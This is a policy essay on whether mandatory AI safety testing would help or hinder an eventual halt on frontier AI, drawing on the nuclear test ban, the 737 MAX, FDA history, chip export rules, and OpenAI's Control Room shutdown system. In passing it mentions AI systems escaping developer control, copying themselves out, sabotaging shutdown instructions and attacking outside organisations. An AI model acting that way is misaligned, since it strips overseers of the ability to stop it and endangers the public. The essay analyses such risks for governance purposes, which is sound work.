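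There is hardly any direct evidence on how a mandate would affect investors. The worry is that official approval would make AI companies look like safer investments, and that the companies would use the extra money to go faster. Approval can greatly increase a drug company's value because the company cannot sell the drug without it. AI developers can already sell most models without approval, so a mandate would not open a new market to them. It could still reassure investors by making lawsuits or sudden government action seem less likely, but a law with real power to block models would also add a new risk for them. The danger therefore seems greatest with a law that lacks this power, particularly if compliance also protects a company in court.

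Companies have a motive to use weak rules to head off stronger ones. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a firm that regulates itself to pre-empt a public regulator, while activists keep up boycotts to make public rules more likely. The model shows that this strategy can make sense for a firm, but not how often firms use it or whether it works.

AI companies have made arguments of this kind. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill, in which he called the immaturity of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had likewise urged the government in 2023 to concentrate on developing the tests. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on such tests in their own safety frameworks. Yew and Judge see it as convenient for the companies to treat the tests as good enough for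 self-regulation but never ready to be required by law.

The companies may have been sincere, since the tests were immature. The argument also didn't keep legislation away for long. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Industry opposition may well have delayed and weakened the law, but it is hard to know how much the voluntary policies contributed. Once a mandate was in force, companies could no longer say that voluntary commitments were enough, though they could still say that the new law needed time to work.

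President Trump has also promoted self-regulation. He said in the autumn of 2026 that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many people evidently remained worried despite the document. In the poll the article describes, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and a third saw a high risk of human extinction.

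### The nuclear test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty gives some support to both sides. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had tried to negotiate a complete ban but could not agree on how to verify it. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions, but experts could not always tell them from earthquakes. The American government wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three. The three countries therefore left underground tests out of the treaty.

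Much of what critics fear from partial measures then happened. Radioactive fallout had driven much of the protest, including campaigns by parents alarmed that it was turning up in milk and children's teeth. The movement shrank after the treaty. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. To help get the treaty through the Senate, President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

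It is less clear how much of the calm came from false assurance. Fallout did decline, so parents had good reason to worry less about it. The Vietnam War soon occupied many of the same activists, and relations between the superpowers had improved since the Cuban missile crisis. A campaign against the partial treaty might not have produced a complete one, because the governments had just failed to agree on how to verify a complete ban.

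Seismologists solved much of that problem over the following decades. Before the treaty, the United States had begun a large research programme, Vela Uniform, which paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismic stations. Kennedy promised the Senate better monitoring as well as more testing, and the tests gave researchers hundreds of explosions to study. From 1976 an international group of experts designed a shared network and practised running it.

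When governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they planned a monitoring system with 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. Ten years later the unfinished system detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Very small or well-muffled explosions are still hard to identify, but monitoring has made a complete ban largely verifiable. The 1963 treaty was only partly responsible for this progress, since the research began earlier and the hope of a complete ban was one of the main reasons for it. Verification wasn't enough to secure the ban. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force, although nearly all countries have stopped testing.

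The 33 years between the treaties are the most discouraging part of the comparison for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. The partial ban also removed the part of nuclear testing that frightened people most directly, while the weapons programmes continued. An AI law could have a similar effect if it prevented attacks on outside organisations but did nothing about how fast companies built more capable systems in private. People would be right to feel safer from the attacks, but they might stop asking about the systems being built in private.

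### The certification of the 737 MAX

Official approval of Boeing's 737 MAX misled people more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017, after delegating much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. They assessed, among other things, MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. One faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change, and the pilots' manual did not explain the system. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people.

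The FAA then told pilots how to respond to the fault. It estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing another 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day. A day later the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the plane, and it did so only on 13 March. Two new planes had crashed within five months, but the FAA, having certified the plane, was in effect waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

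Airlines, pilots and foreign regulators had relied on a judgement that was much less independent than it looked. An AI law that let companies assess themselves, or choose assessors who wanted their business, would invite the same mistake. Regulators would also find errors harder to notice, because AI has no equivalent of the decades of accident records for airliners.

But the case gives opponents of mandates only weak support. Once the FAA decided to act, it could legally stop every American flight of the MAX, and it kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. Certified airliners are also extremely safe on the whole, so the crashes are a reason to fix certification rather than abolish it. The approval did more harm than a weak AI mandate might, because airlines could not have carried passengers on the MAX without it, whereas people already use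 AI models that no regulator has approved.

### Laws that override stronger ones

A weak law can also block a strong one directly, whether or not it makes anyone complacent. Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, paired preemption with audits of the leading developers. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's sponsors introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

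In October, Politico published a weaker draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could have suspended it.

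The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim points out that the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The court would have had to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

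This would have been a hard standard to meet. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused damage or deaths on that scale. A court could act on a risk before the harm occurred, so the power might still have been useful. But in June the Commerce Department had needed only a letter to make Anthropic suspend two models. Under the draft, it would probably have had to go to court first, with much stronger evidence than a report of one way past a model's safeguards.

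Anthropic's experience in June gave it a respectable reason to want a judge involved. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could abuse. He also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as giving auditors better access to information. But fear of presidential abuse doesn't explain why the draft would also override state laws.

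Anthropic has been inconsistent on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts the draft with the company's June statement that states should keep full authority without a strong federal law. After the backlash, Anthropic said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. Amodei then wrote in November that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections, according to Common Dreams.

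The existing state laws don't let anyone stop a model because it did badly on a test, so overriding them would do little harm at first. The greater harm would come from blocking stronger laws that states might have passed later. American cigarette law is a discouraging precedent. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one. Five years later it strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, so the weak law didn't prevent a stronger federal one. But Congress also widened the restrictions on the states.

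A mandate doesn't have to include preemption, since Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further. Members of Congress usually add preemption to win votes from colleagues who would otherwise oppose the bill. Supporting it may lose some members votes at home. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said backing a ban on state AI rules would count against a Democrat in Congress.

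### Demands for a ban after the state laws

Calls for a ban grew after SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in late 2025, which is evidence that partial laws don't greatly reduce the demand for stronger ones. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the plan and 25% opposed it. Support among Republicans was 63%.

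Other polls that autumn found less support for stopping. In a Politico survey described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted it stopped completely. The CBS question was about AI in general, whereas the Sanders and Casar plan would stop only advanced development and mentions a condition for resuming it. Many people may also want a slowdown without having thought about which kind. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans said in October that AI was developing too fast.

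Most voters already wanted strong rules two years before either state law. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported in September 2023 that 63% of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That question came from a different pollster and did not mention a pause, so the change from 63% to 68% doesn't measure the laws' effect. Still, the polls make it unlikely that the laws caused a collapse in public concern.

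Polls could easily have missed a smaller effect, because AI systems attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 and the news probably increased support for a pause. Suppose the news would have raised support from 50% to 75% without the state laws, and the laws reduced that by seven points. Polls would have found 68%, the same figure as if the laws had done nothing and the news had raised support by 18 points. The laws had also had little chance to reassure most voters, because SB 53 had been in force for less than a year and was not widely known, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

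Some people who worked on partial measures have not become complacent. Evan Hubinger, who defended scaling policies in 2023, said in September 2026 that he and other researchers earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. That same month Senator Chris Van Hollen called for a slowdown until rules were in place, including compulsory testing. But both men follow AI closely, and a testing law is most likely to reassure people who don't follow it closely.

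A pollster could test that fairly cheaply by randomly dividing voters into three groups and asking them whether they support a halt. The first group would answer without reading anything. The second would first read a short, accurate description of a testing law, and the third would read the same description with a plain statement that the tests cannot show a much stronger model to be safe. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, but not in the third, the sponsors of a mandate would know that the way they described it affected support for a halt. The same experiment would be harder to run with legislative staff but more useful, because they help decide what happens to the next bill.

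## Judging whether enforcement builds what a halt needs

A government that decided to halt frontier development would first have to find out who was doing it. It would then need the legal power to stop them, staff to check that they had stopped, and a way to tell whether other countries were continuing. No government could set all of this up in a few weeks. According to the capacity reply, enforcing today's imperfect practices would give it a head start, but that depends on which of these tasks the practices help prepare for.

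### What a government would need

The most thorough list comes from people who want a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out about 400 research questions for MIRI's technical governance team. Many concern what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work throughout the world. Taken together, their questions imply that a government would need to be able to:

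1. identify every organisation that can train a frontier model;
2. locate the specialised chips that training needs, including chips that one company rents to another;
3. detect a large training run and tell it apart from other heavy computing;
4. measure how capable models are and how much AI research they can do without people;
5. order a developer to stop, with penalties it would take seriously;
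6. employ enough skilled staff to check that the work has stopped;
7. verify that other countries have stopped, and let them verify the same.

Chips are convenient to control because frontier training takes many thousands of them, large collections are hard to hide, and few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not last. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, developers could spread a training run over many smaller sites, and more countries could learn to make the chips.

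They picture a halt in stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, then a worldwide moratorium that could last decades. The United States might begin the pause alone if its companies had a big enough lead, and use the time to negotiate. With a small lead, it would need China to pause at the same time. American law could therefore supply much of what the early part of a halt requires, but much less of what is needed to sustain it.

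Verification between states is worth having even if neither side trusts the other. Carlsmith gives an example with invented numbers, in which a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes ahead, 60% if its rival rushes ahead first, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country would then do better to rush if it thought the other was rushing, but to hold back if it could see the other holding back.

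Barnett and Scher also ask which parts governments must build long in advance and which they could put together at short notice. Later events give a partial answer. The June order against Anthropic's models came three days after their launch, apparently under a 2018 export law, so officials can act quickly when an existing statute can be read to cover the case. Clarifying the rules on rented chips took much longer. In October 2023 the United States barred Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through third countries, but it left unclear until November 2026 whether they could rent time on chips there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Verification is probably slowest, since seismologists needed decades to make a complete nuclear test ban checkable.

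MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper recommends starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible, because the infrastructure could take years to build. ControlAI, the campaign Alfour advises, has backed a bill that would let the government order a shutdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Prominent advocates of a halt thus accept the part of the capacity reply that says somebody has to build the means of stopping before everyone agrees to stop. They needn't accept that compulsory testing is a good way to build those means. Barnett and Scher also consider support from decision makers the hardest thing to obtain, and a mandate that left legislators complacent would make it harder still.

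### What each practice supplies

| Practice | What it supplies towards a halt | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Staff who know how to examine models; early evidence of danger; estimates of how much computing power a dangerous task takes | Developers who never submit a model; any power to act on the result |
| Published safety frameworks | A list of companies that admit to being above a threshold; draft thresholds a regulator could adopt | An outside check; a promise to stop that the company can't withdraw |
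| Incident reports | Evidence that may persuade officials who doubted the danger | Incidents that a company misses or that fall outside the legal definition |
| Whistleblower protection | A chance of hearing about concealed results or training runs | Regular coverage, since somebody has to come forward |
| Embedded evaluators | Direct knowledge of what a company is building and how much of the research AI does | Companies that don't invite them; legal power to stop work |
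| Chip export controls | Records of who buys and rents large numbers of chips abroad; officials who are used to licensing | American companies' own use of chips at home; what anyone computes on a chip |

Published frameworks may be less useful for a halt than they look. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the critical level of risk, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, although EU law requires companies to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the computing thresholds in the law, and the company writes there that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond what the law requires.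 If the promise to halt appears only in the voluntary document, a regulator may have nothing to enforce.

Judging by the table, model testing builds expertise and produces warnings but does little to find hidden computing power. That seems right, because a test begins when a developer hands over a model, and a developer working in secret won't do that. Even a country with excellent testers could therefore miss an undeclared data centre.

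Officials can still use testing to learn how much computing power to look for. Barnett and Scher want governments to monitor only as much as safety requires, which means knowing how much a dangerous project needs. AISI found that a model took over part of a well-protected simulated network for $168. This suggests that policing training would not be enough, because running a capable model can be cheap once somebody has a copy.

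People inside a company might also notice an undeclared training run. An embedded evaluator could do so if the run fell within the agreed scope. But Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. An engineer who kept the data centre running would probably have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report lawbreaking, and training a model in secret may not be illegal.

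A duty to declare large training runs in advance would fill some of this gap. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that disclosure alone would accomplish much. But declarations would give inspectors something to check. Governments already declare their nuclear material, and inspectors look for discrepancies between the declaration and what they find.

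### The case for starting with weak laws

Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, but he also welcomes weak laws. He thinks some monitoring of developers or hardware has to come first, because regulators couldn't enforce a ban without knowing who could build advanced AI. Compulsory tests and incident reports would also reveal frightening behaviour, and a later law could require a shutdown if test results passed some threshold.

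He grants that campaigners who work on weak laws have less time for strong ones, and he would rather push for strong ones himself. But he thinks an organisation loses little by saying it supports SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither competed with a stronger bill. That is fair for California's law in 2025 but less convincing for New York's final act, which replaced a stronger version.

Winter and Bullock reach a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises. They think a ban on frontier development would be bad policy and that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now. But if AI might soon change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, governments should spend almost any amount to be ready to regulate. The slow parts of getting ready are recruiting experts, setting up secure ways to share information and drafting flexible legal powers. They add that people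 who want much stricter rules should support these preparations too.

Of the preparations they discuss, Winter and Bullock stress hiring most. AI companies can pay many times what governments do, and American federal hiring is slow. They estimate that AISI gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, its American counterpart, and think even AISI gets far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency. They would also require developers to report to a federal agency, and then add independent audits.

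The measures that Winter and Bullock propose would help a government identify developers, measure models and employ staff, but would not let it order anyone to stop. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any major expansion of emergency powers because a president might use such powers to punish opponents. A halt would therefore require another law, even if all their measures were adopted.

Governments can also build much of this without a mandate. Britain set up AISI in 2023 and gave it a large testing staff without first making tests compulsory. Congress could likewise give CAISI more money and a permanent legal basis, as Winter and Bullock recommend, and leave testing voluntary. A mandate mostly adds access. An agency with a right to examine models does not have to bargain for them, and a new administration would find it harder to neglect an agency with annual duties under a statute.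 These are good reasons for a mandate, but they are narrower than the claim that compulsory tests build what a halt needs.

### What American drug laws built

Readers who disagreed with Alfour's attack on evaluators cited the regulation of medicines, which began weak and grew strong. That history supports the reply that enforcement builds capacity more than the dates of the laws suggest, though much of the support concerns inspection rather than testing.

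The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly a transparency law. It banned the sale of adulterated or mislabelled medicines across state lines, and labels had to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. Sellers didn't have to get permission to sell a medicine or test it first. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry enforced the act and hired its first corps of inspectors in 1907, with Walter Campbell as their chief. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded a year later by banning such claims, but only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud people.

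By 1933 Campbell was running the agency, which had been renamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it wanted a new law. The bill stalled in Congress for five years. During that time, in the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether it was safe. The medicine killed about a hundred people, many of them children.

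Selling an untested medicine was legal. The weak law let the FDA seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant that it should have contained alcohol, and it didn't. The law had also supplied the agency's staff of 239 inspectors and chemists, nearly all of whom went looking for the medicine. They used sales records to trace the shipments and recovered most of the 240 gallons that the company had made.

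The 1938 act required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and let the FDA inspect factories. But a company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA had only seven full-time doctors reviewing new drugs. One of them, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the firm that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The firm had meanwhile sent the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely controlled.

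Senator Estes Kefauver's colleagues had removed many of the stronger provisions from his drug bill, but they restored several after the thalidomide story reached the American public in July 1962. The law passed that October required companies to show that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval, and it gave the agency control over human trials.

In both cases the disaster seems to have moved Congress more than the earlier law did, since bills on the subject were already stalled or being weakened. But the earlier law made the response much better. The agency had inspectors in 1937 because of the 1906 act, and Kelsey could block thalidomide because of the 1938 act. It is hard to say whether the weak laws also delayed the strong ones. Congress took 56 years to go from requiring honest labels to requiring proof that a drug worked, and nobody knows how long that would have taken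 without the 1906 act.

The FDA's inspectors in 1937 had to track down bottles rather than analyse them. The nearest equivalent for AI is an official who can trace chips through sales and rental records. Kelsey's job looks more like a model evaluator's, but she could keep a drug off the market by finding the evidence inadequate, and no American evaluator can block a model's release that way.

### What companies and governments had built by late 2026

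The most developed means of stopping frontier work belongs to a company, OpenAI, which in November 2026 announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number still has permission. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the output then ends within 35 seconds, and no job gets any output if Control Room itself fails.

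The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop. Under rules OpenAI described after its August pause, staff had up to 30 minutes to show that a warning was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. By November a monitoring model could itself send the order to stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

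Control Room also stops a model's output, but not necessarily the program that requested it. Cutting off output should end reinforcement learning, because the model can no longer attempt tasks. It might not end pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting existing text. OpenAI can presumably stop pre-training in other ways, but a government enforcing a halt would need to know what they are. It would also need to check that nobody was running models outside the system, which OpenAI now checks for itself.

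Still, Control Room shows that a large company can stop much of its research centrally, so a regulator could reasonably require others to have the same ability. Cost is a reason to make this a legal duty. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored, and a company has less reason to spend that much on monitoring if its rivals don't.

OpenAI has also proposed using perplexity as a common measure of capability for deciding when developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. At the first threshold,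 developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

Perplexity has an advantage over a hacking test because testers can calculate it from the probabilities a model assigns to text, without coaxing the model into attempting a task. But companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. The measure could also miss improvements from reinforcement learning or better tools, which may make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It provides little direct evidence of how much AI research a model can do. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but an outside body would have to check every company's figures before they could trigger a legal duty.

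The US government has made its clearest advance on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies, or companies from 21 other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 53 begins to apply, so the rule covers projects much smaller than today's largest training runs.

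The rule also creates some of the records a halt would need. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Malaysia, a major importer of AI chips, has separately said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

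But whether the rule applies depends mainly on who the customer is. An American company training a frontier model on its own chips in the United States does not need this licence, and a halt would have to start with companies like that. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to expand the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issued it. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules.

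The AI Kill Switch Act, which ControlAI backs, would come closer to giving the government power to order a halt. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026. Developers would have to be able to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

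Even if Congress passed the bill, it would provide a way to deal with one dangerous system after something had gone wrong. It would not stop other companies from training new models. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it is unclear whether an order could apply to a model still in testing, like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack. The inspectors and shutdown procedures would still be useful in a halt.

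### Capacity that comes late, helps companies or goes unused

Timing is the most serious objection to relying on this kind of preparation. The United States took three years to deal clearly with rented chips, which was a fairly visible problem. Better algorithms could also make the new limit obsolete. If developers halved the computing power they needed each year, after three years the 750 chips could do in about 16 months what would take them ten years now. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have many more data centres to watch.

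Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should therefore care about which capacities governments build first. AISI shows that a government with enough money can assemble a testing staff fairly quickly. Accounting for chips has been slower, and MIRI expects it to become harder if more countries make them. A testing mandate would direct effort toward testing, which governments have found easier.

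Companies could also use the new capacity for their own purposes. If they can reliably stop one experiment, they can more easily justify running the others, and OpenAI presents its common standards as a way for progress to continue safely. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that much of the preparation for a halt would also help the US government race for superintelligence. Chip controls, for example, can help enforce a halt or keep American companies ahead. How officials use them depends on who is in charge and what the law allows.

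Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has criticized the Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that rules of this kind can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He wants less regulation than the bill's sponsors do, but campaigners for a halt have a similar worry about testing laws.

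Finally, governments may never use what they build. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally abolished it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the Diffusion Rule, had also proposed that frontier developers report their safety tests and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

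Both of those rules came from the executive branch, which could drop them without asking Congress. The 2018 export law has lasted longer. Congress passed it before any of today's frontier models existed, and eight years later it probably gave officials the authority to force two of those models offline.

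## Deciding whether to back a mandate and what to write into it

A mandate could make a halt less likely by reassuring people, or more likely by adding inspectors and legal powers. It could also reduce the danger directly if no halt ever comes. Nobody has measured any of these effects well, but simple arithmetic shows how large each would have to be to change the decision.

### A rule for weighing the effects

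The rule needs four numbers:

- *h* is the chance of a timely halt if the mandate doesn't pass.
- *c* is the chance of a halt that the mandate adds by building capacity.
- *a* is the chance of a halt that the mandate takes away through false assurance.
- *d* is the share of the remaining risk that the mandate removes if no halt comes.

Suppose for now that a timely halt removes the risk completely. Without the mandate, the chance of facing the full risk is 1 − *h*. With the mandate, the chance of having no halt becomes 1 − *h* + *a* − *c*, but the risk in that case is smaller by the fraction *d*. The mandate therefore reduces the overall risk if (1 − *h* + *a* − *c*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1 − *h*. Rearranging gives the rule:

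*a* − *c* < (1 − *h*)*d* / (1 − *d*)

The left side is the net loss in the chance of a halt, and the right side is the largest loss worth accepting. If *h* is 20% and *d* is 5%, the limit is 4.2 percentage points. A mandate that took away seven points and added four would be worth backing, because the net loss is three points. If it added only two, the net loss would be five points, which is over the limit. If *d* is only 1%, the limit falls to 0.8 points and neither version is worth backing. These numbers, and all others that follow from the rule, are illustrative.

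The size of the danger cancels out, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% should reach the same answer if they agree on the four numbers. But the rule leaves out the cost of the mandate and the benefits of AI that a halt would delay, which matter more to someone who thinks the danger is small.

The insufficiency premise affects the result mainly through *d*. If testing can do almost nothing to make a much stronger model safer, *d* is close to zero, and so is the limit. The mandate is then worth backing only if *c* is at least about as large as *a*. If official approval encouraged companies to go faster, *d* could be negative. If *d* were −2%, the mandate would have to add 1.6 points more than it took away.

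The harm a mandate can do through false assurance is also limited by how likely a halt would be without it. Even if the mandate ended any chance of a halt, the risk would be 1 − *d* instead of 1 − *h*, which is lower whenever *d* is larger than *h*. For example, someone who thinks a halt has a 2% chance and a mandate would remove 5% of the risk should back the mandate however much false assurance it creates. Someone who opposes it on these grounds must believe both that the tests are weak and that a halt has a reasonable chance.

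The rule is too strict on mandates because it assumes that a halt removes all the risk. A government might miss a secret project or lift the halt too early. If a halt removed only half of the risk, the limit in the first example would rise from 4.2 to 8.9 points.

Campaigners may put effort into the mandate that they would otherwise have put into a halt, so *a* should include any chance lost that way. Capacity is useful only if it exists when a government decides to stop, so *c* should be the chance it would add if ready, multiplied by the chance that it is ready in time. The table shows numbers that people with different views might choose.

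| View | *h* | *d* | *c* | *a* | Net loss | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are nearly useless and the law would take pressure off legislators | 20% | 1% | 5 points × 20% ready = 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | Oppose |
| Weak laws build the institutions that strong ones need | 20% | 5% | 10 points × 50% ready = 5 | 3 | −2 | 4.2 | Back |
| Unsure about both effects | 20% | 3% | 5 points × 40% ready = 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | Back, narrowly |
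| A halt is infeasible and safety methods mostly work | 1% | 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 42 | Back |

The unsure reader's answer could easily change. If she lowered her estimate of the chance that the capacity will be ready from 40% to 25%, her net loss would rise to about 2.8 points and she should oppose the mandate.

The carbon tax experiments give a rough idea of what *a* might be. Adding a mild environmental measure reduced support for the tax by between an eighth and two fifths. If the chance of a halt fell in the same proportion, a starting chance of 20% would drop by between 2.5 and 8 percentage points. That is probably too pessimistic for voters, most of whom would never hear of a testing law, but it might not be for legislators, whose reactions matter more and are harder to study. No comparable experiment exists for *c*, so a supporter who sets it at ten points is relying on historical cases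 such as the FDA.

### A drafting checklist

A bill's sponsors can do little to change *h*, but their wording affects the other three numbers. Seven provisions would help most, and each has a drawback.

1. **The developer bears the burden of proof.** It must show that a model is safe enough before work continues, so weak evidence no longer favours release. This raises *d*. The cost is that regulators will hold back many harmless models. If they couldn't tell the safe models from the dangerous ones in the earlier example, the 80 safe ones would have to wait along with the 20 dangerous ones.

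2. **The developer declares its assumptions.** Barnett and Thiergart proposed this, and it lets a reader see, for example, that a result depends on the model having tried its best. A public list of what nobody tested would help attackers, though, so some of it would have to stay confidential. A company can also write one account for the regulator and use another itself. Zvi thinks Anthropic has already done this, since it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. Lawmakers could demand the documents that executives actually used, but executives might then write less down.

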